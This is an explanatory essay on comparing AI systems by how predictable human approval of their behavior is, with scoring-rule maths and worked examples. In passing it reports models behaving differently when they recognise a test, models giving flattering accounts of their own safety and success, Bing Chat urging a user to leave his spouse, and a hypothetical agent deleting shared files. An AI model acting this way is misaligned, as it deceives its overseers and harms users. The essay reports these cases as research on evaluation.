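# Comparing AI systems by how well human approval of their behavior can be predicted

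## What is predicted, by whom, and how the error is measured

Researchers usually compare AI systems by how often each one succeeds at a fixed set of tasks, or by how often people prefer its answers to a rival's. Systems could also be compared by how well someone can predict whether people will approve of what each one does. Suppose two assistants, A and B, answer the same 1,000 requests. People approve or disapprove of every answer, and each assistant gets 800 approvals. Before either assistant answers, a predictor reads the requests and estimates the probability that people will approve of each assistant's answer. For A, it gives 95% to 800 of the requests, and people approve of 760 of those answers. It gives 20% to the other 200, and people approve of 40. For B, it finds no pattern and gives 80% to every request.

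The proposal is to compare AI systems by how well people's approval of their behavior can be predicted, rather than by counting approvals. Approval means a person's recorded positive or negative judgment of something an AI system did, such as a rating, a preference or an accepted request. An approval predictor is a person or model that estimates the probability that people will approve of a system's behavior in a given case. The prediction error is the average gap between those probabilities and the judgments later recorded. Under the proposal, if the same predictor has a lower error for one system than for another on the same requests, that is evidence that the first system is safer.

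The proposal draws together related work and is not an established benchmark. The closest papers each cover part of it. *PredictaBoard* (Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues, 2025) scores pairs of a language model and an outside predictor, but the predictor forecasts whether the model's answer will be correct. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) compares 15 models by how well each agent's stated confidence matches its success at tasks. *Prompt-to-Leaderboard* (Frick, Chen and colleagues, 2025) predicts human votes but reports the error for a whole pool of chatbots together.

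### The action, the outcome and the reaction

A prediction about an AI system can be about what the system will do, what the outcome will be, or how people will react. *Predictable artificial intelligence* (Zhou, Casares and colleagues, 2026) separates actions from outcomes with the example of a self-driving car. Nobody can predict every maneuver of a trip, partly because other drivers and pedestrians move unpredictably. Passengers only need to know whether the car will get them there safely, which can be predictable. In the paper's illustration, six cars have the same average success rate of 62.5%. Two cars' failures depend on a single feature of the trip, either how winding the road is or how foggy the weather is. Predicting the failures of two others requires both features. No simple function of the two features predicts the failures of the last two.

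In another of their examples, a passenger who has just eaten a heavy dinner asks for the shortest way home, but the car takes a peaceful detour because the shortest route is winding and has made this passenger sick before. A forecast of safe arrival holds on either route, but forecasting approval also requires predicting whether the passenger will be grateful or resent the car for ignoring an instruction.

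Approval depends on how the outcome is judged as well as on the outcome itself. Zhou and colleagues treat this judgment as a second source of chance, in addition to the randomness in the system's behavior, and it matters most when people do the assessing. But approval is also coarser than the outcome, which can make it easier to predict. If a couple would be happy with any of a hundred wordings of their wedding invitation, their approval is easy to predict even though the wording is not.

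Published results cover actions, outcomes and reactions, and a finding about one does not necessarily hold for another. Blandfort and Pawar (2026) study actions in *Strangers to Themselves*. One of their tests measures, subject by subject, how often a model abandons a correct answer when a user pushes back. Pacchiardi and colleagues study outcomes, and Frick and colleagues study reactions.

### Before or after the output

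Zhou and colleagues call a predictor anticipative if it runs before the system does, and reactive if it also uses the system's output, as a filter that screens finished answers does.

Tools for predicting approval divide the same way. Frick and colleagues trained a language model to read only a user's prompt and output a strength score for each of 130 chatbots on that prompt. The difference between two chatbots' scores gives the probability that a person will vote for one over the other, before either has answered. A reward model, which learns from human judgments to score outputs, works later because it needs the finished answer, and it takes no account of which system wrote it. Developers commonly use its scores to train other models. *From User Behaviors to Satisfaction Judgments* (2026) describes a predictor that works later still. It receives a search query, the AI-written overview and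 a list of signals from the user's behavior, and estimates the user's satisfaction on a five-point scale.

Systems are best compared on early predictions, made before the predictor reads the answer. Once a predictor has read the answer, it no longer has to anticipate what the system will do, and its remaining error comes from misjudging people's taste or missing a flaw. Even a very erratic system could therefore do well with a reactive predictor, which reads the answer first, if its good and bad answers were easy to tell apart. Pacchiardi and colleagues bar their predictors from using the model's output but allow them to use its internal activations, the numbers a network computes while it processes the prompt. They exclude the output partly because a persuasive answer could sway a predictor that sees it.

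Zhou and colleagues hold that judging is easier after seeing the output, but the evidence on coding agents is less clear. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) asked a second agent, built on the same model as the one doing the work, to estimate the chance of success on 100 programming tasks. One version of this second agent saw only the task and the existing code, while another also saw the finished patch. They then measured how often a randomly chosen success had received a higher estimate than a randomly chosen failure, where 50% is chance. Between the early and late estimates, this figure fell from 62% to 58% for GPT-5.2 Codex, from 64% to 55% for Claude Opus 4.5, and from 53% to 51% for Gemini 3 Pro. With so few tasks, none of these differences is statistically significant, so the results show only that seeing the finished work did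 not clearly help. On one task, the early agent estimated 45% and correctly noted the main risk, while the agent that saw the patch, which looked plausible but failed, estimated 82%.

Those agents were predicting whether code would work. Seeing the finished answer may well help more in predicting approval, since people often judge an answer by the same surface plausibility that misled the reviewing agent.

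### Scoring the predictions

Two standard scores turn a list of probabilities and verdicts into a single error figure. Write $p_i$ for the probability of approval that the predictor gave in case $i$, and $o_i$ for the verdict, with 1 for approval and 0 for disapproval, over $N$ cases. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between them:

$$B = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - o_i)^2$$

Lower scores are better, and 0 is perfect. A forecast of 0.7 scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if people approve and 0.7² = 0.49 if they do not. If people approve in 70% of such cases, the average score is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. Zhou and colleagues use this figure to show that even the best possible predictor does not reach 0 when the outcome depends on chance.

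Log loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the predictor gave to what actually happened:

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[o_i \ln p_i + (1-o_i)\ln(1-p_i)\right]$$

Lower is better here too. The same forecast of 0.7 scores −ln 0.7 ≈ 0.36 if people approve and −ln 0.3 ≈ 1.20 if they do not. If people approve in 70% of such cases, the average score is about 0.61.

The Brier score and log loss are both proper scoring rules, which means that a predictor gets its best expected score by reporting its actual probability estimate. They differ in how heavily they penalize confident mistakes. If a predictor gives a 99% chance that people will approve an answer and they reject it, the penalty is 0.98 on the Brier score, which has a maximum of 1 per case, and 4.6 on log loss, which has no maximum. A single forecast of 100% that turns out wrong makes the average log loss infinite.

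In the opening example, assistant A has a Brier score of 0.07 and a log loss of 0.26, compared with 0.16 and 0.50 for B. Under the proposal, A's lower error is the evidence in its favor.

The gap arises because the predictor lacks discrimination for B, meaning that it can't give higher probabilities to the answers people will approve of. The predictor is calibrated for both assistants, so when it gives answers a 70% probability of approval, for example, people approve of about 70% of them. People approved of 760 of the 800 answers in A's 95% group and 800 of B's 1,000 answers.

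It is useful to measure calibration and discrimination separately, since calibration is much easier to fix. Kaddour and colleagues found that the GPT agents reviewing finished patches stated probabilities 42 percentage points away from the true success rate on average, and that a simple rescaling cut this to about 1 point. Rescaling leaves the estimates in the same order, so it doesn't help identify which patches will fail. Rabanser and colleagues also found that the two measures improved unevenly across model generations. Recent agents are noticeably better calibrated about their own success, but while their discrimination has generally improved on a benchmark of customer-service tasks, it has not noticeably improved on one of open-ended assistant tasks.

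The last quantity is the base rate, the share of all cases in which people approve of a system's behavior. The opening example deliberately sets it at 80% for both assistants. When approval is common, a predictor can score well by always predicting the base rate. *MemoryBench* (2025) cites user feedback that is roughly 86% likes and 14% dislikes; a predictor that always gave an 86% chance of a like would get a Brier score of 0.12 on that feedback without reading any requests. Real systems have different base rates, so their raw scores need adjusting before anyone compares them. The verdicts may also cover only a small share of what a system does. The simulated users in *MemoryBench*, for example, leave a like or dislike only 6.5% of the time.

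### People, the system itself, or an outside model

People predict how well an AI system will perform whenever they decide that a question isn't worth asking a chatbot, but they don't predict it very well. Zhou and colleagues describe experiments by Dreyfuss and Raux in which people's forecasts of an AI system's success had an average Brier score of about 0.25, compared with 0.15 for a calibrated predictor. Answering 50% every time would also score 0.25. The participants judged the system as they would judge a human, so they lost trust in it after one mistake on a question they found easy and trusted it too much after one success on a hard question.

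*Perceived System Predictability* (2026) develops a scale for how well users feel they can predict a system. Users could rate a system highly on this scale and still forecast it badly, so their ratings cannot replace a measurement of forecast error.

The system can also forecast itself, but it is usually overconfident. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) had models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families estimate their chance of success on 1,140 Python tasks before attempting them, and every model overestimated. In the tests by Kaddour and colleagues, agents that reviewed finished patches predicted success rates of 73%, 77% and 61%, while the true rates were 35%, 22% and 27%, respectively.

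Models are no better at predicting their own actions. Blandfort and Pawar compared models' predictions with their measured behavior on nine evaluations, using a correlation where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none.

| Basis of the prediction | Average correlation with measured behavior |
|---|---|
| The model's account of itself, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model's account of itself, with the exact test questions | 0.24 |
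| The model's account of "capable AI agents in general", with the same questions | 0.28 |
| The average measured behavior of other models | 0.53 |

A model's description of itself seems to be mostly a flattering description of AI assistants in general. Models reported less harmful behavior when asked about themselves than when asked about a generic agent.

Zhou and colleagues report a study of four GPT-3 models in which the models' own confidence gave Brier scores of 0.096 to 0.122, slightly better than the 0.125 to 0.144 of an outside predictor. However, that confidence was available only after the model had run. Even accurate self-prediction has a problem when used to compare systems. If systems A and B each make the forecasts about themselves, a lower error for A may only mean that A is better at forecasting.

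The predictor can also be an outside model, often called an assessor, that learns from records of how a system did on earlier cases. In the GPT-3 study, the assessor needed no output from the model it was judging. Rejecting every request that the assessor gave less than a 1% chance of success avoided 46% of the failures and lost 1.5% of the correct answers. An outside predictor can also use the system's internal activations. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) trains linear probes on these activations to estimate the chance of success before the model generates any output. The difficulty these probes measure is specific to the model and differs systematically from human judgments of difficulty.

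Frick and colleagues showed that an outside model can forecast people's reactions too. They trained on up to 1.5 million votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors compare two anonymous answers, and tested on 41,507 further votes. A predictor that used only the chatbots' average ranking beat a coin flip, and reading the prompt improved on the average ranking by several times that margin. Because each vote compares two systems, the forecasting error can't be attributed to either system alone. They also modeled the option "both bad", which gives information about a chatbot's absolute quality and is closer to approval in the proposal's sense.

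An outside model is the natural choice of predictor for the comparison, because researchers can train it in the same way, on equally long records, for every system. The error still depends on both the system and the predictor, so Zhou and colleagues define unpredictability as the lowest error that any predictor in a chosen family can reach.

### Where the idea comes from

In the 2010s the AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed approval-directed agents as an alternative to machines that choose whatever action best serves a goal. Such an agent estimates the rating a human overseer would give each possible action after considering it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating. In chess, it plays the moves the overseer thinks are good, even if other moves would win. Christiano accepted this limitation because the agent's failures seemed milder. If the overseer rates carelessly,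 the agent would probably do little, whereas an agent with a badly specified goal may work against its users and hide the problem.

Reward models brought predicted approval into practical training. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed people pairs of one- to two-second video clips of a simulated robot or a video game and asked which they preferred. They fitted a reward function to these choices by minimizing cross-entropy (log loss), so that a clip with a higher total reward had a higher predicted probability of being preferred. The paper describes this function as a "preference-predictor". The simulated robot was then trained to maximize the predicted reward and learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of human time.

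The interest in the prediction error itself comes from a research program called Predictable AI. Its founding paper, *Predictable Artificial Intelligence*, first appeared in October 2023, and the journal version followed in January 2026. In it, Zhou and colleagues argue that predictability should take priority over performance. They mainly want to predict correctness and safety, but they also include user satisfaction and likes on a video platform among the things one could predict.

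Approval-directed agents and reward models both use predicted approval to choose behavior, and in both, prediction error is a fault to reduce. The proposal leaves the behavior unchanged and uses the error as information about the system. The two uses can interfere with each other, because developers may already have trained a system to gain the approval that the predictor forecasts.

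## The argument that predictable approval is evidence of safety

A lower prediction error is a fact about forecasts. Getting from there to a claim about safety takes four premises:

1. When people foresee that they will disapprove of what a system does, they can act first, by refusing the case or adding supervision.
2. People's approval reflects whether the behavior is safe.
3. A predictor that is accurate in testing stays accurate in deployment.
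4. Errors measured on different systems lie on one scale, so an error of 0.07 for one system is better than 0.16 for another.

If all four hold, the system with the lower error is safer to deploy.

Premises 2 to 4 each face a serious objection. People may approve of harmful behavior, and *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) argues that the most dangerous systems are often those that seem competent and make people less skeptical. Accuracy in testing may not carry over to deployment, because models sometimes recognize a test and behave differently. OpenAI's *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* gives this as one reason to doubt that traditional evaluations track behavior in deployment. The scale of the Brier score depends on how often a system succeeds, which Pacchiardi and colleagues consider a drawback for comparing models directly. Premise 1 is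 stronger, and most of the argument's appeal comes from it.

### Acting on a foreseen failure

Pacchiardi and colleagues introduce their benchmark with two self-driving systems. Car A always detects pedestrians by day but often fails to at night. Car B performs better overall, but its failures are random, so its driver never knows when to step in. Pacchiardi and colleagues conclude that car A is safer because its driver knows to take the wheel after dark.

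A warning of this kind leaves time to reject the input, pass it to a more reliable system or put a person in charge. Researchers have studied the simplest response, refusing to answer, since 1970. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) explains why developers cannot always fix a weakness with more training instead. Sometimes the input lacks the information needed for a correct answer, so more data doesn't help. For example, a dark image may not show a pedestrian, however many dark images the model was trained on.

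Engineers already design for this. *Image Quality Dependent Degradation for AI Systems* (2026), from the German Aerospace Center, gives the example of switching from a camera to LiDAR, which measures distance with laser light, when visibility is poor. Its own design keeps the camera and monitors image quality. The network prioritizes accurate predictions when images are clear and detecting as many objects as possible when they are poor.

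Microsoft's Bing Chat offers a case closer to human approval. Soon after the preview launched in early 2023, users found that the chatbot could turn hostile or declare its love in long conversations, and it urged one user to leave his spouse. Microsoft responded by limiting the length of conversations, which Rabanser and colleagues read as an implicit admission that the system became less reliable as a conversation went on. Microsoft could set this limit without predicting what the chatbot would say, because it only needed to know that the problems tended to occur late in long conversations.

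Supervision achieves much less when people can't foresee where a system will have trouble. Zhou and colleagues note that keeping a person at the wheel can even make things worse if that person can't tell early enough which conditions will be difficult. Foresight matters less when people check the system's work anyway. Rabanser and colleagues contrast coding assistants, whose work a person reviews before it takes effect, with customer-service chatbots that act directly. They write that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be useful as an assistant but is unacceptable as an autonomous system.

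### When the predictable car causes less harm

To put invented numbers on the example of the two cars, suppose each makes 700 trips by day and 300 at night. A trip counts as a failure if the driver, human or machine, fails to notice a pedestrian. Car A never fails by day but fails on 20% of night trips. Car B fails on 3% of trips, both by day and at night.

| Who drives | Failures with car A | Failures with car B |
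|---|---|---|
| The car, on every trip | 60 | 30 |
| A person at night, who fails on 2% of trips | 6 | 27 |
| A person at night, who fails on 15% of trips | 45 | 66 |

Without any help, car B causes half as much harm as car A. If an alert driver takes over at night, car A's failures fall by 90%, but car B's total changes little, because the driver prevents 9 failures and adds 6 of their own. To get car B's total much lower, the driver would have to take over by day as well, and a driver who fails on 2% of trips would still have 20 failures if they drove all 1,000.

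Car B ranks higher if the driver is bad enough. With a person who fails on 15% of night trips, car A has at least 45 failures, while car B on its own has 30. The two cars tie when the person fails on 10% of night trips. Car A's advantage also depends on the driver taking over when the forecast indicates they should. If a driver who fails on 2% of trips takes over on only half the nights, car A has 33 failures, which is more than car B has on its own.

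Both lapses are plausible. *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (2026) notes that even highly trained operators get tired, lose attention and come to treat deviations from procedure as normal. It recommends measuring how much safer the people and the AI system are together, instead of testing the system alone.

Refusing a case also does some harm. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) gives the standard condition for refusing, known as Chow's rule. If a mistake has a loss of 1 and a refusal has a loss of $c$, the best policy is to refuse whenever the chance of a mistake is at least $c$. If canceling a trip is 15% as bad as a failure, the best policy is to cancel all of car A's night trips, where the chance of failure is 20%, and none of car B's. But 300 cancellations are as bad as 45 failures, so car A still does worse than car B, even with a good forecast of which trips to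 cancel.

### Chan's prediction evaluations

Car A's driver already knows about the failures at night. The developer of a new AI model may have no such knowledge, because users will try things that no evaluator thought of. Alan Chan, in *Evaluating Predictions of Model Behaviour* (2024), published by the research organization GovAI, proposed a way to check. In a "prediction evaluation", someone sees a model's results on one set of tests and must predict its results on another set without running them. Chan's main example imagines a regulator that has to approve high-risk models before release:

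1. The regulator looks at the tests that the developer has submitted and builds new ones, for example with the same type of task but more varied inputs.
2. It places the developer in a monitored environment where the developer cannot run the new tests on the model.
3. It describes the new tests to the developer in detail.
4. It asks, for each test, whether the model will succeed.
5. The developer answers yes or no each time.
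6. The regulator compares the answers with what the model actually does.

If the developer gets only about half of the answers right, no better than guessing, Chan takes this as evidence that the developer poorly understands how the model's behavior carries over to new situations. The regulator might then ask for more tests, require closer monitoring or block deployment until the predictions improve.

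Failed predictions are stronger evidence of poor understanding than successful predictions are of good understanding. In *Towards understanding-based safety evaluations* (2023), the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger observed that one could predict a model's behavior by training a similar model and watching what it does, without understanding either model any better. For example, Blandfort and Pawar found that the average behavior of other models predicted a model's behavior better than its own account of itself did. Chan suggests comparing a developer's predictions with those of a control group that knows only basic facts about the model, such as its size and the computing power used to train it. This would catch some of these cases, because a developer that predicts worse than the control group probably doesn't understand its model well.

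Chan notes that overestimating a model's safety may be worse than underestimating it, because it can lead to a harmful release. The Brier score penalizes both errors equally. A forecast of 90% approval receives a penalty of 0.81 if people disapprove, as does a forecast of 10% if they approve. A regulator could penalize overconfidence about safety more heavily, but this would give developers a reason to exaggerate their models' dangers. To counter this, Chan suggests grading the reasoning behind each prediction, or looking for developers who exaggerate consistently across several evaluations.

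Chan is unsure whether prediction evaluations are worth running. A developer who doubts that its tests cover enough could run more. If the additional results also look safe, the developer might be justified in trusting the model even though some of those results were surprising. This is a problem for the whole argument because a model can be hard to predict and still be safe, and direct testing may show that with less effort than forecasting does.

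Another doubt is that accuracy may vary too little, between predictors or between models, to be worth measuring case by case. If people predict every model's test results badly, a bad score says little about any one model. Recent work suggests that neither the predictions nor the differences are hopeless:

- *Anticipatory Evaluation of Language Models* (2025) had language models forecast benchmark scores from written descriptions of the experiments. On the forecasts made with high confidence, the average error was as low as 9.9 points.
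- *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) predicted how often a model would give unsafe or sycophantic answers in a new domain, using its rate in a familiar domain and a formula fitted to other models. On a score where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing the average, 32 of 90 tests came out above 0.9. For unsafe answers the median was 0.67, and 7 of 50 tests fell below 0.

Accuracy varies widely. Some of this variation comes from the score, which can drop far below 0 when the true rates hardly differ. The tests also cover many combinations of model and domain, so the variation alone doesn't show that some models are more predictable than others across domains.

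Scores under Chan's procedure also depend on the developer, so a poor score could reflect either a confusing model or a weak evaluation team. Using the same predictor for every system avoids that ambiguity.

### Whether predictability should come before performance

Chan treats prediction as one check among several, but Zhou and colleagues want predictability to take priority over performance. Their argument relies on a safety envelope, the set of conditions in which a system is predictably safe. To stay inside it, an operator needs a rule that rejects any case where the probability of harm is too high. That rule is only as good as its probability estimates, and a high average success rate doesn't show which cases to reject.

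Zhou and colleagues give an example from the Animal-AI Olympics, a competition in which AI agents attempt navigation tasks. One entry, Sparklemotion, was more accurate than another, Juohmaru, but much less predictable, and they suggest that weighing both qualities could favor Juohmaru.

The reply is that foreseeing harm is different from avoiding it. If nobody takes the wheel, car A's failures are just as predictable, but it has twice as many as car B. The AI researcher Alex Turner ran into the same problem with a stricter forerunner of Chan's idea. *Ban development of unpredictable powerful models?* (2023) proposed that before deploying a model, developers should have to predict the probabilities it gives to each possible next piece of text, on prompts chosen by the government. A commenter pointed out that the rule, read literally, would let developers release a model that they reliably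 predicted would cause harm. Turner answered that the test was for predictability, not safety. Turner also withdrew an earlier claim that passing the test would be sufficient for deployment, and stopped endorsing the post in March 2024.

Rabanser and colleagues share the concern, although they too would accept more frequent failures if people could predict them. They warn that an agent can be consistent and well calibrated while pursuing goals that its user doesn't share. They also leave safety out of their overall reliability score, because an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes catastrophic harm in the remaining 1% could still have a good average.

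Predictability should therefore not always take priority over success rate. As the two cars show, whether greater predictability makes up for a lower success rate depends on how good the fallback is and whether people use it. Zhou and colleagues also make the weaker claim that a more predictable system is preferable if all else is equal. This claim avoids the problem because it doesn't require trading success rate for predictability.

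When comparing two systems by how predictable human approval of their behavior is, the most important thing to hold equal is the approval rate. Their failures must also be about equally serious. Rabanser and colleagues describe two imaginary file-management agents that both succeed on 80% of tasks. One occasionally misnames a folder, while the other has permanently deleted shared documents. People might disapprove of both equally often, but the difference in harm would outweigh any difference in predictability.

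Under those conditions, and if premises 2 and 3 hold, the argument supports the modest conclusion that the more predictable of two systems with equal approval rates is easier to deploy safely. Assistants A and B from the opening example both had 800 of their 1,000 answers approved. Suppose a person can handle 200 requests in place of the assistant. For A, the predictor identifies the 200 requests with a 20% chance of approval, and people disapprove of only 40 of the 800 answers that A still gives. For B, the predictor can't distinguish between requests, so whichever 200 the person handles, people disapprove of about 160 of B's remaining answers. To reduce that number to 40, the person would have to handle 800 requests.

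## Making error scores comparable between systems

Assistants A and B are easy to compare because they answer the same requests, have the same approval rate and are tested with the same predictor. Real systems usually differ in at least one of these ways, and any such difference can change the prediction error even if neither system is really harder to predict. Premise 4, that errors measured on different systems lie on one scale, therefore holds only after adjusting for these differences.

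### What the error depends on

In *Predictable Artificial Intelligence*, Zhou and colleagues write unpredictability, the lowest expected error within a chosen family of predictors, as a formula:

$$\mathbb{Q}(p, \mathcal{E}, \mathcal{F}_b) = \min_{\hat{p} \in \mathcal{F}_b} \; \mathbb{E}_{\langle i,s,u\rangle \sim \mathcal{E},\; v \sim p(V \mid \langle i,s,u\rangle)} \; S\big(\hat{p}(V \mid \langle i,s,u\rangle),\, v\big)$$

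The symbols have these meanings:

- $\langle i,s,u\rangle$ is a single case, made up of a task $i$, a system $s$ and a user $u$. The distribution $\mathcal{E}$ gives how often each combination occurs. To compare two systems, an evaluator fixes $s$ and works out $\mathbb{Q}$ once for each.
- $V$ is the outcome to predict, which here is approval, $p$ is its true probability in each case, and $v$ is the recorded verdict.
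- $\hat{p}$ is a predictor, and $S$ is a proper scoring rule such as the Brier score or log loss.
- $\mathcal{F}_b$ is the family of predictors allowed, and the budget $b$ limits what it costs to train and run them. In the paper's self-driving example, the family consists of simple logistic formulas that use at most $b$ features of a trip.

Evaluators cannot measure $\mathbb{Q}$ directly, so they train one predictor and measure its error on a sample of cases. Apart from sampling noise, that error is at least as high as $\mathbb{Q}$.

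The error score can also change while the system stays the same. Suppose half of the requests to an assistant are about coding and half are legal, and people approve of 90% of its coding answers and 50% of its legal answers. Half of the legal requests come from lawyers, who approve of 10% of the answers, and half from other people, who approve of 90%. A predictor given only the kind of request can do no better than predict 90% approval for coding answers and 50% for legal answers.

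| Change to the setup | Lowest possible Brier score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.17 |
| The predictor can't see the kind of request | 0.21 |
| Coding requests make up 90% of the total | 0.11 |
| The predictor can also see whether the user is a lawyer | 0.09 |
| None of the users are lawyers | 0.09 |

Zhou and colleagues note that one could calculate unpredictability for GPT-5's answers to a single user, Alice, or for its answers to all users. The results may differ, because a system that is predictable for Alice may not be predictable for everyone else.

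They also report Brier scores for several ways of predicting whether agents would succeed in the Animal-AI Olympics. Always predicting the most common outcome with certainty gave a score of 0.453. Using the average success rate of all agents reduced it to 0.248, and using each agent's own success rate reduced it to 0.176. A model that also used every recorded feature of the task reached 0.148. Success rates alone therefore accounted for most of the improvement.

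### Why a high approval rate lowers the error

Suppose people approve of 95% of system X's answers. The predictor finds no pattern and always predicts 95%, so its Brier score is 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475. People approve of 60% of system Y's answers, but the predictor can divide the requests into two halves. It correctly predicts 90% approval for one half and 30% for the other, so its Brier score is 0.5 × 0.09 + 0.5 × 0.21 = 0.15.

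Raw error makes X look about three times as predictable as Y, although the predictor can't distinguish X's good answers from its bad ones. X's error is low because people approve of nearly everything it does. Pacchiardi and colleagues point out that if a system succeeds in a share $q$ of cases, a predictor that always predicts $q$ gets a Brier score of $q(1-q)$, which is 0.24 for a rate of 60% and 0.0475 for a rate of 95%. To match X's error on Y, the predictor would have to eliminate 80% of the error it would get by always predicting Y's approval rate.

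Foreseeing Y's failures doesn't make up for how many there are. Over 1,000 requests, people disapprove of 50 of X's answers and 400 of Y's. If the operator refuses the 500 requests on which Y is expected to do badly, people still disapprove of 50 of the 500 answers Y gives. X also gives 50 bad answers, but it answers all 1,000 requests. Y could still be safer if its bad answers did much less harm.

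### Three adjusted scores

The simplest adjustment is the Brier skill score, which compares the predictor's error with the error from always predicting the system's own approval rate:

$$\text{Skill} = 1 - \frac{B}{q(1-q)}$$

A skill of 0 means the predictor does no better than always predicting the system's approval rate, and 1 means perfect prediction. X has a skill of 0, while Y has a skill of 1 − 0.15/0.24 = 0.375, because the predictor has learned something about Y and nothing about X. Ranking the systems by skill reverses their ranking by raw error, but neither measure alone shows which system is safer. Y has the higher skill even though people disapprove of 10% of the answers in its better half, compared with 5% of X's answers overall.

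The skill score must use each system's own approval rate as its baseline. In the Animal-AI results, the best predictor scores 0.40 against the average success rate of all agents but only 0.16 against each agent's own rate. The higher score partly reflects differences in success rate between agents, which a table of success rates would already show.

Skill also becomes unstable when people approve of almost everything. If the predictor's estimates are all 5 percentage points too low, each system's Brier score rises by 0.0025. This lowers Y's skill by 0.01 but X's by 0.05, because X's base-rate error is about a fifth of Y's.

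Pacchiardi and colleagues use a different adjustment, which the decision scientist Robert Winkler published in 1994. Write $c$ for the system's approval rate, with $p_i$ and $o_i$ as before. Winkler's score is

$$W = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{(c-o_i)^2-(p_i-o_i)^2}{D_i}, \qquad D_i = \begin{cases} c^2 & \text{if } p_i \le c \\ (1-c)^2 & \text{if } p_i > c \end{cases}$$

The numerator is how much better the forecast did in that case than the approval rate would have done. The denominator rescales this gain according to how far the forecast could have moved in that direction. For a calibrated predictor, the average gain at a forecast $p$ is $(p-c)^2$. Y's forecasts of 90% and 30% are both 0.3 away from its approval rate of 60%, so the average gain is 0.09 for each. Dividing by 0.4² = 0.16 for the higher forecast and 0.6² = 0.36 for the lower one gives 0.56 and 0.25, which average to 0.41.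 X again gets 0.

Winkler's score and the skill score define 0 and 1 the same way, but they can differ widely in between. Suppose a system has 95% approval, and its predictor correctly gives 100% to nine-tenths of the cases and 50% to the rest. Its skill score is 0.47, because people approve of half the cases given 50%. Its Winkler's score is 0.92, because each case predicted with certainty scores 1. Winkler's score also penalizes misplaced certainty severely. If the predictor gives 100% and people disapprove, that case scores −39 for a system with 95% approval, compared with −4 for one with 60%. A few such cases can decide a comparison between two systems with high approval rates.

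The last of the three scores is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which Kaddour and colleagues used for their reviewing agents. It is the chance that a random approved case received a higher prediction than a random disapproved one, with ties counting as half. X has an AUROC of 0.5. Y has an AUROC of 0.81, because the half of its answers with 90% forecasts contains 75% of the approved answers and 12.5% of the disapproved ones.

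| System | Approval rate | Brier score | Skill | Winkler's score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 0.07 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.88 |
| B | 80% | 0.16 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| X | 95% | 0.0475 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Y | 60% | 0.15 | 0.375 | 0.41 | 0.81 |

AUROC is convenient for comparing systems because guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1, whatever the approval rate. But it depends only on the order of the predictions, so it doesn't measure calibration. If Y's predictor gave 99% and 98% instead of 90% and 30%, the AUROC would still be 0.81. An operator who refused every request with a forecast below 90% would refuse nothing, and people would disapprove of 40% of the answers.

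Pacchiardi and colleagues tested 492 pairs of language models and predictors, using three classification methods. XGBoost did worse than the other two methods on Winkler's score, which they took as a sign of poor calibration. Most pairs did about as well as guessing or always predicting the average. Only a few were clearly better, with an AUROC near 0.7 or a Winkler's score near 0.15.

AUROC also doesn't show how many false alarms an operator will face. Y's predictor gives low forecasts to half of the answers. That half includes 87.5% of the disapproved answers and 25% of the approved ones, so 70% of the answers in it are disapproved. If a predictor flags the same shares of disapproved and approved answers for a system with 95% approval, its AUROC is still 0.81, but only 16% of the answers it flags are disapproved, so someone who takes over the flagged requests would mostly redo work that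 people would have liked.

Each score leaves something out, so evaluators should report the approval rate and calibration alongside any measure of skill or discrimination. Pacchiardi and colleagues rank their pairs mainly by rejection curves, which show how the success rate changes as an operator refuses more of the cases forecast to go badly.

### When a predictor suits one system better than another

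These scores adjust for approval rates, but they can't correct for a predictor that works better on one system than on another. Research on reward models and AI judges (language models that grade other models' answers) suggests this is a real problem.

*On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (Singh, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether judges trained on older models' answers could grade newer models' answers. The questions had known answers, and each test showed the judge one correct and one incorrect answer from the same model. On the math problems, the weaker models were right 17% to 26% of the time on a single try, and the stronger ones 42% to 50%. The tests used the same questions for both groups of models.

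Judges trained on the weaker models' answers were less accurate when they graded the stronger models. This happened for all three judge models and all three training methods, on both math problems and multiple-choice questions. Training the judges on the stronger models' answers instead raised their accuracy on those answers by up to 7.6 percentage points in the math tests. These judges still graded the weaker models' answers about as well as judges trained on those answers.

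A newer system could look less predictable than an older one because the predictor was trained on old records. How much the predictor improves when retrained on newer records shows how much of the gap comes from outdated training data. Any gap that remains may be a real difference between the systems, such as mistakes that are harder to spot.

The labels in these tests measured correctness, not approval. *DualEval* (2026) checked two reward models against human preferences, using the same pairs of answers for both models and only pairs where people had a clear favorite.

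| Type of request | Pairs | Proprietary reward model | Public reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 195 | 73.9% | 57.3% |
| Math | 120 | 87.5% | 70.8% |
| Miscellaneous | 200 | 71.5% | 65.5% |
| Generic | 376 | 74.2% | 59.6% |

The choice of reward model changed the accuracy by up to 17 points, and the type of request changed it by up to 16. The results don't separate the pairs by which system wrote the answers, but they show that a system used mainly for math could appear more predictable than one used mainly for coding, even if the two behaved identically on each type of request.

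A reward model can also be biased toward systems related to it. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) had reward models built on different base models rank answers from eight language models to 977 prompts. Reward models tended to rank answers from their own base model's family higher than other reward models did. Because every reward model ranked the same answers, differences in quality between the eight language models can't explain this. The effect was slight but statistically significant, and it persisted when the reward models were separated by training data. A predictor that shares a base model with one of the systems being compared may therefore overestimate approval for that system.

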